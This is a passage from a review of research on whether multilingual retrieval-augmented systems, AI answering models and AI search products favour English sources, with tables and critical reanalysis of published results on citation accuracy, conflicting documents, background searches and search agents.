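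The results in *LANGSAE EDITING* don't fit a simple explanation based on script either. The researchers point out that removing the language features helped most for languages with distinct scripts, and recall for Chinese questions rose by 42 points. But recall for Hindi, which also has its own script, rose by only 8 points, less than the 14 for Portuguese. Before the correction, Chinese questions also retrieved almost no wrong passages in Japanese, and fewer than in Portuguese, although Japanese uses thousands of Chinese characters. If shared characters raised a passage's rank, they should have retrieved many. Researchers could test the effect of script directly by rewriting Korean passages in Latin letters and checking whether their ranks change.

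Tokenisation, which splits text into the short pieces (tokens) that a model processes, is another possible cause. A model's vocabulary often has whole words for English but only fragments for smaller languages. The same content then takes more tokens, so a long document is more likely to exceed the model's limit, which was 512 tokens in the tests by Goworek and colleagues. This should rarely affect passages of 100 words.

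In the caption tests, Manea and colleagues found that accuracy correlated only weakly with how compactly a model's tokeniser splits a language. The average correlation was 0.30, which could easily be chance with so few languages. Qwen 3 scored nearly as well in Greek (70.5%) and Hindi (69.5%) as in English (72.3%), even though the Qwen models split Greek and Hindi into 2.8 times as many tokens as English.

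## How does the answering model treat sources in different languages?

Even when a system retrieves the right passage, the answering model may ignore it, misread it or cite a different one. In controlled tests, models generally use and cite a source more reliably when it is in the language of the question. Some models, but not all, also favour English sources when the question is in another language. This preference is hard to separate from difficulty in reading other languages.

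### Citing a translated source

Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Nepotism*, tested whether a model still cites the right document after its language changes. They started with 270 English questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Each question came with an average of 3.5 relevant English documents, which people had found with the search engine Bing. The test had four steps:

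1. OpenAI's o3 wrote a short answer to each question and cited one document after each sentence.
2. Three other models each picked the document that best supported the sentence, and a separate program checked that the cited document implied it. The researchers kept 792 sentences for which at least two of the three models agreed with o3 and the program confirmed the match.
3. Google Translate turned the cited document into one of eight other languages, while the remaining documents stayed in English.
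4. The model under test received the question, the documents and the sentence, followed by an opening bracket, and had to supply the document's number.

The test covered six open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. When the cited document was in English, accuracy ranged from 60.0% for Aya 23 8B to 86.2% for Gemma 3 27B. Every model was less accurate when the document was in any of the other languages. The table shows the average drop across the six models in percentage points, calculated from the published results. The second column shows the main test, and the other two show variations discussed below.

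| Language of the cited document | Other documents in English | No documents in English | Other documents in English, second translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 8.1 | 5.4 | 11.5 |
| French | 8.8 | 6.4 | 18.4 |
| Russian | 9.7 | 6.6 | 14.7 |
| Chinese | 11.1 | 9.7 | 26.0 |
| Korean | 12.4 | 8.2 | 17.6 |
| Arabic | 12.8 | 8.7 | 51.3 |
| Bengali | 18.0 | 10.1 | 28.1 |
| Swahili | 23.9 | 16.9 | 30.5 |

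The largest fall in accuracy in the main test was 37.6 points, for Aya 23 with Swahili, a language it doesn't officially support. Accuracy still fell by 32.2 points for Qwen3 8B, which does support Swahili.

Citation accuracy fell most for documents in the middle of the list. Language models often overlook the middle of a long input, and most of the six models cited middle documents least accurately even in English. With three or four documents per question, the middle is usually second or third place, so a foreign-language document can be at a disadvantage even when the reranker places it near the top.

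Some wrong answers were not document numbers, so Ki and colleagues repeated the test and allowed only valid numbers. The average falls in accuracy were similar, at 8.4 points for Spanish and 22.8 for Swahili. But Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy with English documents dropped from 85.9% in the first test to 51.0% in the second. Ruling out invalid answers can't turn a right answer into a wrong one, so something else must have changed between the two runs.

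A model can cite a document without using it. To check whether the models used the documents they cited, the researchers removed sentences from the documents and estimated which one most affected the model's probability of producing the statement. For all six models, that sentence came from the cited document most often when the document was in English. The preference for English therefore affects more than which document the model cites.

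### Preference or difficulty?

As in the caption tests by Manea and colleagues, lower accuracy could reflect difficulty with a language rather than a preference for English. A variation in which Ki and colleagues translated all the documents for a question helps to separate these explanations, because it left no English document to prefer. Accuracy then fell by an average of 9.0 points, compared with 13.1 when the other documents were in English.

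About two-thirds of the effect therefore remains without any competition from English documents. That competition accounts for only about 4 points on average, and for 7 to 8 points in Bengali and Swahili. The remainder is better evidence of difficulty than of a preference for English, since the model had no English documents to favour. The researchers nonetheless take it as a sign that the preference persists.

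The translated documents could also be worse than the originals. However, Ki and colleagues found that an automatic score of translation quality had almost no correlation with citation accuracy within each language. The preference for English also remained when they used a second translation model, TowerInstruct.

The second reply partly supports the objection. With TowerInstruct, the average drop in accuracy nearly doubled to 24.7 points, and the drop for Arabic rose from 12.8 to 51.3 points. The researchers describe TowerInstruct as the stronger system, but its document translations had lower quality scores than Google's in six of the eight languages, with by far the largest gap in Arabic. Translation clearly affects accuracy in this test. But accuracy also fell further in Spanish and Russian, where TowerInstruct's translations scored higher than Google's. The quality score must therefore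 miss something important, which also weakens the first reply.

A smaller experiment in the same paper answers the objection better. Llama 3.3 70B wrote reports in response to English questions, using documents originally in Chinese, Persian and Russian. The researchers either translated everything into English or left the documents from one language untranslated. Citations fully supported 34.4% of the sentences when everything was in English, compared with 27.9% when the Chinese documents stayed in Chinese, 23.2% for Russian and 13.3% for Persian. Translation errors can't explain this result, since the English versions were the translations, but the automatic grader may have been better at checking English citations.

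Translating the English documents into Swahili and back into English would be a useful control for the main test. If models cited the resulting English documents about as accurately as the originals, translation errors could not explain the fall in accuracy for Swahili.

### Questions in other languages

When the question is in English, an English source may have an advantage because it is in English, because it matches the question's language, or both. To separate these effects, Ki and colleagues translated the questions and had o3 write new answers in each language. They then put the cited document in either English or the question's language, did the same for the other documents as a group, and compared the four combinations.

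In 28 of the 48 combinations of model and language, accuracy was highest when the cited document was in the question's language and the others were in English. In another 7, it was highest when all the documents were in the question's language. It was highest with an English version of the cited document in only 13 combinations, six of which involved Llama 3.3 70B.

These counts overstate the preference for the question's language. If the other documents are also in the question's language, switching the cited document from English to that language raises accuracy by an average of only 1.5 points. The researchers also ran both tests on MIRACL, a collection of questions and Wikipedia passages that includes material originally written in each of the eight languages, and found a much larger effect. The table gives averages over all models and languages, calculated from their results.

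| Questions | Advantage of the English version, English questions | Advantage of the question-language version, other questions | Machine-translated version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 13.1 | 1.5 | Always the non-English one |
| MIRACL | 18.7 | 10.8 | Always the one that doesn't match the question |

If the two advantages are additive, we can separate them in the same way as for the retrievers that Amiraz and colleagues tested. Half the sum of the two figures is the advantage of matching the question's language, and half the difference is the advantage of being in English. The advantage of matching is 7.3 points for the Reddit questions and 14.8 for MIRACL, and the advantage of English is 5.8 points for the Reddit questions and 4.0 for MIRACL.

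Translation errors in the Reddit test always count against the non-English version, which inflates the advantage of English. In MIRACL, they always count against the version that doesn't match the question's language, which inflates the advantage of matching. The less distorted estimates are therefore about 7 points for matching the question's language and 4 for English. Both figures are rough because MIRACL has different questions in each language, and machine translation into English is usually better than translation out of it.

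### A relevant foreign passage or an irrelevant English one?

In practice, some retrieved passages are irrelevant, so Ki and colleagues gave the models one relevant and one irrelevant passage for each of 231 English questions from MIRACL. The irrelevant passages were often on the right topic but didn't answer the question.

With both passages in English, the models cited the relevant one 89.8% of the time on average. Translating only the relevant passage lowered this to 86.2%. Accuracy fell in 41 of the 48 combinations of model and language and rose in six. Translating only the irrelevant passage raised average accuracy by 4.1 points, so the models were better at rejecting a wrong passage when it was not in English.

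In one example, the question was how long the Omo River is. The Korean passage gave the length, 760 km, but the model cited an English passage about the rivers that join to form the Omo.

When a model has only two passages to choose from, language sometimes changes which one it cites, but relevance usually matters more. The researchers conclude that language seems to influence citations more than relevance does, but their figures show the opposite. Apart from the two weakest models, Qwen3 8B and Aya 23, the models chose the relevant foreign-language passage over the English one between 86% and 97% of the time. Only Aya 23 with Swahili, at 56.7%, came close to choosing at random.

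### When sources disagree

Language could matter more when sources contradict each other, because the model can't choose between them by relevance alone. Sharma, Murray and Xiao (2025), in *Faux Polyglot*, tested this with documents about a made-up festival and a made-up war, so that models couldn't answer from memory. Each subject had two conflicting versions. The festival documents, for example, disagree about whether the festival's planet is full of minions or wonders, and each war document takes one side.

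The researchers translated the documents into English, German, Chinese, Arabic and Hindi. They gave five answering models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, the two versions in various pairs of languages. They compared each answer with reference answers based on one version or the other.

The models favoured the version in the question's language or, when neither version was in that language, the one in the higher-resource language. Both patterns held for facts and for opinions, so people who ask about the same war in different languages could get different accounts of it. Retrieval adds to the problem, because across eight embedding models, 68% of the first ten results were in the question's language, compared with 20% under an even split.

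Östling and Kurfalı (2026), in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, ran a larger test with 12 models and five languages. They hid two conflicting sentences in up to 25,000 words of real news articles. One sentence might name John Delcroft as the original singer of a made-up band called Cinderfax, and the other John Ashwren. They asked the model for the singer's name, then swapped the languages of the two sentences and asked again. If the model gave the name from the English sentence both times, its answer had followed the language.

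The models nearly always gave one name without mentioning the conflict. With only 1,000 words of text, GPT-5.2 did so in all 2,400 trials. But the researchers had told the models to answer with only the full name. When they dropped that instruction, GPT-5.2 gave both names in 37% of trials, though it still gave only one in most. The main result therefore understates how often GPT-5.2 detected conflicts.

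Östling and Kurfalı also underestimate how often the choice followed the language. They say that other factors decided at least 90% of cases, because no pair of languages had more than 97 language-driven choices out of 1,200. But each model's 1,200 comparisons cover all ten pairs of languages, so each pair has only 120. GPT-5-mini made the 97 choices between English and Russian, so its choices followed the language in 81% of comparisons for that pair. Across all pairs, with the longest texts, GPT-5.2's choices followed the language in 54% of comparisons, and the 12 models averaged 32%.

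These shares alone don't prove a preference, since a model that picked names at random would appear to follow the language half the time. The table shows how often each language won when the choice followed the language, calculated from the published counts for the longest texts. A model that picked at random would favour no particular language, so every figure would be about 50%.

| Language of the sentence | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | Other ten models |
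|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 86% | 46% |
| German | 63% | 68% | 55% |
| Turkish | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Chinese | 34% | 44% | 75% |
| Russian | 24% | 12% | 17% |

GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini strongly preferred English. The other ten models, taken together, preferred Chinese and Turkish, and English lost slightly more often than it won. Russian lost more often than it won with all 12 models. The lead for Chinese depended on text length, and with 1,000 words, English and Chinese were about level across the 12 models.

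The language of the question mattered too. GPT-5.2 chose the Russian sentence in 67% of its language-driven choices when the question was in Russian, but in no more than 20% when it was in another language. It preferred English in all five question languages, choosing the English sentence at least 87% of the time in each.

The researchers can't explain why Russian did so badly. The models had no similar trouble finding names when all the text was in Russian, and an unfamiliar script can't be the reason, because Chinese did well. The spelling of the names may be a cause. Russian normally respells foreign names in Cyrillic, while the Chinese example in the paper keeps them in Latin letters, which makes them easier to copy into an answer in another language. All the surnames in the study sound English, so using names native to each language would help test this.

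### Do similar answers show a preference?

Park and Lee concluded that answering models prefer languages written in the Latin alphabet, but their method doesn't measure which sources a model uses. They gave a model one set of retrieved passages and had it write the answer in eight languages. They then embedded the eight answers, calculated each one's average similarity to the others, and treated the language with the highest average as the most preferred.

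In the paper's own example, the question was which type of air pressure goes with rising warm air. GPT-4o-mini correctly answered "low pressure" in the languages that are legible in the paper. The Spanish answer scored 0.932, the English one 0.918 and the Korean one 0.906. All three state the same fact, so the differences can't show that the model preferred one source over another. They probably reflect wording and the way the embedding model represents each language.

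The choice of languages also favours the Latin alphabet. Four of the eight are French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, which share much of their vocabulary and grammar. A Spanish answer can therefore resemble answers in three closely related languages, an advantage that a Korean answer lacks. Human translations of a single sentence would probably produce a similar ranking, even though no model had chosen between sources. The scores might show that a model answers inconsistently in some languages, but only after subtracting the scores that such translations would get.

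### Answers in the wrong language

In a second experiment, Park and Lee measured the effect of passage language more directly. They retrieved passages in several languages and translated them all into one language before the model answered. The table gives the character 3-gram recall of the answers to Korean questions.

| Answering model | Passages in mixed languages | All passages in English | All passages in Korean |
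|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 8B | 40.6 | 38.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.2 | 26.5 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.5 | 22.9 | 49.4 |
| Phi-4 | 26.8 | 20.2 | 49.3 |

All four models scored much higher with Korean passages, even though the translations could only have lost information. But the scores don't show whether the models understood the English passages, because the reference answers are in Korean and a correct answer in English scores almost nothing. The four models' scores differ by at most 0.6 points with Korean passages and by up to 18 with English ones. The models may have found the right facts about equally often and differed mainly in how often they replied in Korean.

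Jang and colleagues scored Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on correctness and reply language. The model did worse on both when the passage was in English than when the same passage was in the question's language. They used XQuAD, a reading test with 1,190 questions about 240 paragraphs, all available in 12 languages.

The model received no competing passages in this test, so the harm came entirely from the mismatch between the language of the question and that of the paragraph. A retriever that finds the right fact in a different language from the question can therefore lower the quality of the answer, even if the answering model does not favor sources in any particular language.

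The two measures overlap, however, because Jang and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly. A right answer in the wrong language therefore counted as an error. Exact matching also favors paragraphs in the same language as the question. XQuAD's answers are phrases from its paragraphs, so a model with a Korean paragraph can copy the Korean answer word for word. With the English paragraph, it has to translate the phrase and can easily choose a different wording or spelling. Grading by bilingual people would show how much of the loss comes from real misunderstanding.

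Clearer instructions might prevent many replies in the wrong language. In the test by Chirkova and colleagues, an explicit instruction in Korean was enough to fix the problem. Jang and colleagues tested only one model and didn't compare different instructions, so their result may overstate the problem for a system with a well-designed prompt.

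## Do AI search products and search agents favour English?

AI search products such as ChatGPT often search in English when the question is in another language. Some cite mostly English websites, while others cite mostly sites in the language of the question. In a recent test of search agents, which run many searches in a row, few failures came from searching only in English. More often, the agents tried another language but picked the wrong one or stopped too early.

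### How live search differs from the laboratory pipeline

Most of the laboratory systems search a fixed collection once, with the user's question as the query, whereas a live product writes its own queries and searches the open web, usually through a commercial search engine. Rudzki's *ChatGPT searches in English, even when you don't* describes a case in which ChatGPT was asked in Spanish for the best cosmetics brands. It first searched in English for "best cosmetic brands skincare makeup top brands". It then searched in Spanish but added the word "global", which was not in the question. The answer named no Spanish brands.

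Language can affect the result at several points. The model decides whether to search, what to search for and in which language. The search engine ranks the pages, sometimes partly by the user's location, and the model chooses which results to use and cite. Outsiders often see only the citations, so they can't tell which step favoured English.

Agents search repeatedly and use what they find to write the next query. Some developers leave the choice of language to the agent. *MARS* (2026) instructs its agent to choose which language edition of Wikipedia to search, and warns that the edition in the question's language may not be the best one.

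### ChatGPT's background searches

Peec AI, the analytics firm that published Rudzki's article, reported in February 2026 that 43% of ChatGPT's background searches for non-English prompts were in English. It analysed over 10 million prompts and 20 million searches, and kept only cases where the user's location matched the language, such as Polish prompts from Poland. About 78% of the non-English prompts led to at least one English search, ranging from 66% for Spanish to 94% for Turkish.

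Peec AI's *ChatGPT fan-outs doubled in length in four months* gives an average of 2.3 to 2.8 background searches per prompt. If that average also holds for non-English prompts, a 43% English share would mean about one English search per prompt and one or two in another language. ChatGPT therefore seems to add English searches to local-language ones more often than it replaces them.

Peec AI has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells tools that help companies appear in AI answers, and the article recommends one of them to businesses worried about being overlooked. The prompts came from the firm's own platform, so they probably lean towards questions about products and brands. The article also doesn't explain how Peec AI identified the language of a search, which is difficult when a query consists mostly of product names. At one point Rudzki writes that every non-English session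 included an English search, which contradicts the 78% figure.

Press coverage such as Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Search Often Switches To English In Fan-Out Queries* repeats the firm's figures without checking them against other data. Search Engine Land, another trade publication, reported a separate analysis of dozens of multilingual websites, in which ChatGPT strongly favoured English pages but Google's AI search and Microsoft's Copilot did not. The analysts measured which pages the products favoured, not how many background searches were in English, so the 43% figure still comes from only one company's data.

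### The mental health audit

In *Sources of Truth*, Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026) recorded the sources that three free products cited in answers about mental health. The products were ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overview, a summary that appears with search results. Seven annotators collected the answers between 25 June and 20 July 2026, without logging in.

The annotators asked 20 questions in English and three of them in Spanish, Japanese, Ukrainian, Hindi, Nepali and Twi, a language of Ghana. The three were about how doctors diagnose depression, where people with suicidal thoughts can find help, and which sources of mental health information are trustworthy. They asked each question with and without a request to list sources, five times each way. This produced 1,140 responses with 15,942 citations.

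On the three shared questions, the products cited an average of 12.3 sources in English and 9.2 in the other languages. ChatGPT averaged 17.5 sources in English but 4.3 in Twi. Based on the published averages, that difference accounts for about 85% of the overall gap between the two languages. Perplexity cited between 8.6 and 10.2 sources in every language.

ChatGPT cited no sources in 33% of its Twi responses and 23% of its Japanese ones, and Google's AI Overview cited none in 30% of its Hindi responses. Japanese is a high-resource language, so a lack of text can't fully explain the missing citations.

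These percentages also come from only 30 responses per product in each language, so 33% is 10 responses. ChatGPT answered each Twi question 10 times, so a single question that never produced citations could account for the whole figure. Annotators were also told to repeat a question up to five times if no sources appeared. If they recorded only the last attempt, the published figures would understate how often people who ask once get no sources.

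A supplementary test points to one possible cause. Nguyen and colleagues sent the same questions to models through the companies' developer interfaces, where searching was optional for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. They report how often it searched overall and in English, which is enough to calculate the combined rate for the other six languages.

| Request | English questions | Questions in other languages |
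|---|---|---|
| Without asking for sources | 19% | 4% |
| Asking for sources | 99% | 77% |

The English figures cover all 20 questions and the others only three, so the comparison is not exact, and ChatGPT may use a different model. But the comparison suggests that people who ask in other languages may get fewer sources partly because the model is less likely to search at all.

### Local websites and local languages

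Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether the cited websites suited the language of the question. They first counted national domains, such as .jp for Japanese. These domains made up 38.0% of citations for the high-resource languages (Japanese and Spanish), 20.8% for the medium-resource ones (Ukrainian and Hindi) and 3.3% for the low-resource ones (Nepali and Twi). They then also counted pages on other domains whose web address indicated the right language, such as the Spanish section of MedlinePlus, a US government health site.

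| Language | National domains | National domains and native-language pages elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 77.3% | 78.4% |
| Ukrainian | 31.1% | 42.6% |
| Hindi | 11.8% | 35.9% |
| Spanish | 11.3% | 46.2% |
| Nepali | 3.9% | 24.9% |
| Twi | 2.5% | 37.6% |

The high-resource average of 38.0% combines two very different results, and measured by national domains, Spanish is closer to Hindi than to Japanese. The broader measure is fairer to Spanish and Twi, but it puts Twi ahead of Hindi, although far more Hindi text exists online. The researchers inferred each page's language from its web address and did not check the pages, some of which could be machine translations. The measure also counts websites under Ghana's domain as suitable for Twi, even though many are in English, the country's official language.

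All the annotators were in the United States, which may be why Spanish questions led mostly to Spanish pages on US government sites. Translation could also matter, since the published Spanish question about suicidal thoughts lacks a verb and uses a phrase that means roughly "suicide ideals".

One product may have searched in English in the background to answer a Hindi question about diagnosing depression. It linked to tickets for the musical *Hamilton* alongside pages on the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale. The question did not mention Hamilton, so the product probably searched for the scale by its English name.

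### Comparing products with ordinary search

A product can cite many English pages just because the search engine behind it returns them. In *Generative Engine Optimization*, Chen and Chen (2025) therefore compared ordinary Google results with those from four AI models that could search the web. They wrote 100 requests for product rankings, such as the best laptops, and translated them into Chinese, Japanese, German, French and Spanish.

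Over three-quarters of the websites in Google's own results were in Japanese for Japanese requests, but a similar share were in English for Chinese requests. The search version of GPT-4o and Perplexity's Sonar Pro cited more sites in the language of the request than Google did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cited far more English sites and often reused the same ones across languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash cited English sites and sites in the language of the request about equally.

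These results are hard to reconcile with the industry reports about ChatGPT. The conflict could come from newer models, differences between the consumer product and the developer interface, or Chen and Chen's method. They had GPT-4o classify each website, rather than each page, as English or the other language, so a Spanish page on a mostly English site would count as English.

Google's AI overviews also seem to use different sources depending on the query's language. Li, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, submitted 500 queries from Bing users, both in English and in Chinese translation. The published counts imply that only about 6% of the websites in Google's Chinese overviews also appeared in its English ones, although the answers were similar in meaning.

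This makes it unlikely that Google mainly translates answers from a common set of English sources. But the Chinese and English Wikipedias count as separate sites here, and a site that appears only for Chinese queries can still be in English. Search results also vary between attempts, so repeating the English queries would show how much overlap to expect when the language stays the same.

Baidu, the Chinese search engine, produced an AI overview for 82% of Chinese queries but only 4% of English ones.

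*Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands* (Żatuchin, 2026) covers more languages but provides less evidence about English. In its main dataset of 131,514 citations for questions about 66 brands, Wikipedia was the most cited site in 11 of 12 languages. The exception was Lithuanian, where a business newspaper's site came first. The ranking combines all of Wikipedia's language editions, so it doesn't show whether answers to Polish questions cited Polish or English articles.

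Żatuchin also found almost no association between the question's language and the type of source (0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1). But 77% of the citations with a web address were in the catch-all category "other web", so a shift from Polish shops to English ones would not show up if both were in that category. The data come from Rankfor.AI, a company affiliated with Żatuchin that makes tools for tracking brands in AI answers.

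### Separating language from location

A Spanish question from Mexico differs from an English question from the United States in both language and location. Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Web search in Latin America*, varied the two separately. They asked questions about 1,901 news events in nine Latin American countries, in both English and the local language, and set the user's location to either the United States or the country concerned. They compared four AI models with Google, Bing and Yahoo.

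For local users asking in their own language, 41.3% of the news outlets that search engines returned were domestic. The share was lower for all four AI models, by between 3.6 percentage points (GPT-4o mini) and 11.6 (Perplexity). For the other three combinations of language and location, the results varied by model. AI search therefore reduced the share of domestic news consistently only for local users asking in their own language, who are the most likely to want it.

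Kerche and colleagues recorded the country of each outlet, not its language. A Mexican user who gets a newspaper from Spain instead of a Mexican one gets less domestic news but no more English. All four models are now old, and two, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, were small. GPT-4o mini's shortfall was not statistically significant compared with Google alone.

*The Language of the Question Selects the Market* (2026) separates language from location and reports that language itself affects product recommendations. But the answers had no citations, so the study can't show whether the recommendations changed because the system had found different sources.

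### When an agent's evidence is in another language

An agent can recover from a bad first search by searching again, which should reduce the harm from a biased retriever. In *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 830 difficult English questions with a fixed collection of documents. They translated documents containing the evidence into 11 other languages, from German to Wolof, and left some in English.

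The best agent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, answered 64.7% of the questions correctly with the original documents. Its score fell to 48.8% when each question's documents were in a mix of languages, and to 42.3% when they were all in one assigned language. Three smaller agents using the same retriever, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, lost between 20 and 23 points.

Most of the loss came from searching rather than reading. When the three smaller agents received all the evidence directly, translation lowered their scores by only 4 to 13 points. Extra searching helped but did not close the gap. At its highest effort setting, GPT-OSS-20B made about 29 searches per question and answered 15% of questions correctly with translated documents. With the original documents, it reached the same score at its lowest setting, using about two searches per question.

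Accuracy by language doesn't follow the usual division between high-resource and low-resource languages. Qwen3.6-35B answered 28% of questions correctly when the evidence was in German, 17% in Swahili, 16% in Chinese and 4% in Japanese. Each figure is based on about 70 questions, so small differences mean little, but Japanese was clearly much harder than German.

All the questions were in English, so the test can't separate a preference for English from a preference for the question's language. Lu and colleagues describe translating only the documents with the evidence. If the distracting documents stayed in English, a retriever with either preference would rank many of them above the documents with the evidence. That would make the test harder than one in which both kinds of document are equally likely to be in English.

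### Tasks that English can't solve

*COCOONBENCH* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 tasks that require searches in at least two languages. In one, the clues to the town of Čelinac are a church and a person that the question describes but doesn't name. The benchmark's Wikidata data include a French name for the church and a Serbian name for the person, but no language has names for both, so an agent needs to search in French and Serbian to follow both clues.

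The researchers required that the hidden people, places and things that make a task multilingual have no English or Chinese name in the data. They also ran searches in one language at a time and removed any task whose answer appeared in the results. They then gave each task to ten models in English, Chinese and a third language linked to one of the clues. All the models searched with Google.

Average accuracy ranged from 33.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 69.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. The language of the prompt made little difference overall. In matched comparisons, accuracy with the third language was 0.7 points higher than with English and 1.7 points lower than with Chinese, and both differences could be due to chance.

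For each wrong answer that they could classify, Zeng and colleagues recorded the earliest point at which the search had failed.

| Where the search failed | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Stayed in the prompt's language or got stuck in English | 5.8% |
| Switched to a language that didn't help | 22.2% |
| Used some of the needed languages but not all | 37.8% |
| Used all the needed languages but didn't find all the evidence | 32.3% |
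| Found strong evidence for the answer but still answered wrongly | 1.9% |

Sixty percent of the errors involved a wrong language or an incomplete set of languages. A simple preference for English therefore does not seem to be the main problem, since that should have made the first row the largest. Searching in more languages would not be enough to fix this, because agents also need to work out which languages are relevant.

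Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest share of its errors in the first row, at 15.5%. But it also made the fewest errors overall, so those in the first row amount to 4% or 5% of all its attempts, about the same as for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

The 5.8% probably understates the role of English. An agent counted as having used a language after one query or one opened page, so an agent that searched 30 times in English and once in French would appear in the third row of the table. After reaching a needed language, agents that went on to fail made 40.9% of their queries in English, compared with 33.5% for those that succeeded. Relying on English may have caused some of those failures, or agents may have returned to English because they were already stuck.

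The categories also depend on the language of the prompt. Suppose a task needs French and Serbian, and an agent searches at length in Serbian and Russian but never in French. If the prompt is in English, this search counts as incomplete, because the agent used one of the two languages it needed. With a Serbian prompt, though, using Serbian no longer counts as progress, so the same search counts as a switch to the wrong language. This could explain much of why wrong-language errors were more common with prompts in the third language (34.3%) than with English ones (14.4%). Zeng and colleagues interpret the increase as a sign that such prompts mislead agents.

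The benchmark's tasks limit what it can show about English in everyday use. Because the hidden names don't exist in English, English searches often return nothing useful, which gives an agent a strong reason to try another language. With an ordinary question, an English search usually returns something plausible, and the agent may stop there even if a Korean or Polish page has a better answer. Researchers could test this with questions that English pages answer adequately but pages in another language answer better.

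## Who gets worse answers, and what else do they lose?

Systems score much lower on Korean or Chinese versions of a question than on the English original. Most of that gap comes from the scoring, the answering model or a lack of text, and less comes from the choice of passages. Other losses, such as getting sources in a language the reader doesn't know or paying more for the same text, affect partly different groups.

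### Scores by question language

Park and colleagues gave three answering models the same MKQA questions in eight languages, with passages from the English Wikipedia and the edition in the question's language. The table shows the character 3-gram recall of the answers.

| Question language | Qwen3-235B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 70.1 | 58.3 | 60.8 |
| German | 63.8 | 53.5 | 54.2 |
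| Spanish | 63.8 | 55.1 | 56.2 |
| Arabic | 47.8 | 40.8 | 43.6 |
| Japanese | 46.6 | 44.3 | 44.7 |
| Thai | 40.7 | 31.7 | 36.8 |
| Korean | 40.1 | 36.0 | 34.2 |
| Chinese | 37.5 | 30.8 | 33.1 |

English ranks first and Chinese last with all three models. A lack of text or training data can hardly explain the Chinese result, since Chinese is a high-resource language and Chinese companies developed both Qwen and DeepSeek.

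The order follows the writing system more closely than the amount of text. The three languages at the top use Latin letters and the other five don't. Finnish, which also uses Latin letters, fits the pattern. With Llama-3.1-8B, Wang and colleagues measured 58.1 for Finnish questions and 29.2 for Japanese ones, although far more Japanese text exists.

Some of this comes from the measure, which penalises names that are in English or spelled differently from the reference. When Chirkova and colleagues checked answers by hand, up to 13 of the 50 Russian answers and 8 of the 50 Chinese ones were correct but contained such a name or a stray foreign word, compared with none of the French ones. The Chinese reference answers were incomplete for 11 of the 50 questions, compared with 1 in French.

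The retrieved passages lacked the answer in 9 of 50 Chinese cases and 8 of 50 French ones. These samples are small, but they show no sign that search was much worse for Chinese. Yet in the main experiment with the English Wikipedia, French scored 62.6 and Chinese 29.1.

### How much of the gap comes from the choice of passages?

To test what would happen if the search never failed, Chirkova and colleagues also gave Command-R-35B the gold passages from English Wikipedia and compared its scores with those it got using passages BGE-M3 had retrieved from the same source.

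| Question language | Score with retrieved passages | Gap to English | Score with gold passages | Gap to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 70.2 | | 71.2 | |
| French | 66.5 | 3.7 | 70.4 | 0.8 |
| Russian | 54.9 | 15.3 | 60.5 | 10.7 |
| Korean | 33.9 | 36.3 | 44.1 | 27.1 |

Perfect retrieval closes most of the small French gap but only a quarter of the Korean one. The other 27 points of the Korean gap must come from reading the passages, writing the answer or scoring it. The quarter that comes from search arose because BGE-M3 was worse at matching Korean questions to English text. It was not language preference, because every passage was in English.

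Some of the 27 points may reflect the difficulty of answering in Korean from an English source. All four models Park and Lee tested scored nearly 50 on Korean questions when the passages were in Korean.

The best-of-several test by Wang and colleagues, which kept the best answer from any one language's passages, gives a rough estimate of how much a better reranker could help. With Llama-3.1-8B, English led Korean by 44.6 points using the usual passages and by 38.3 when both languages kept their best answer. The gap with English narrowed only slightly for Chinese (48.4 to 45.5), by about a third for Arabic (37.4 to 25.7), and by more than half for German (7.3 to 2.8). Repeated attempts inflate all the best-case scores, so these changes don't reflect passage choice alone. Still, as in the gold-passage test, most of the gap remains for Korean and Chinese.

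A large gap also exists before the system searches anything. *Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive Task* reports MKQA scores with and without multilingual retrieval.

| Answering model | No retrieval: high-resource | No retrieval: low-resource | With retrieval: high-resource | With retrieval: low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.5 | 30.3 | 63.7 | 45.4 |
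| Command-R | 48.7 | 31.8 | 63.9 | 45.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 47.4 | 30.9 | 62.1 | 43.6 |

Retrieval narrowed GPT-4o's gap from 25 points to 18 but widened the gaps of the two smaller models by 1 or 2 points. Even with a biased search, it raised scores for speakers of low-resource languages by 13 to 15 points with every model, compared with no retrieval. A less biased search might have helped them more.

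One result suggests instead that search causes the whole gap. Park and colleagues held the retrieved passages fixed and had a model answer the original questions in seven languages. Scores ranged only from 62.5 for German to 63.7 for Arabic. But the Korean score of 62.8 is far above the 44.1 that Chirkova and colleagues measured with gold passages. A stronger model seems unlikely to explain all of that difference on a measure that penalises respelled names. Perhaps the model answered in English and the team scored it against English references, which would make the seven tests almost the same.

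### Questions about local matters

MKQA uses questions from English speakers, translated into other languages. Chirkova and colleagues repeated their experiment with XOR-TyDi QA, a set of questions that speakers of each language wrote. The answers come from Wikipedia in that language or in English.

| Question language | MKQA, English Wikipedia | MKQA, local Wikipedia | XOR-TyDi, English Wikipedia | XOR-TyDi, local Wikipedia |
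|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 45.9 | 36.3 | 52.9 | 65.5 |
| Finnish | 55.8 | 45.2 | 45.2 | 58.9 |
| Japanese | 42.7 | 28.8 | 25.2 | 30.0 |
| Korean | 32.2 | 31.5 | 33.4 | 40.8 |
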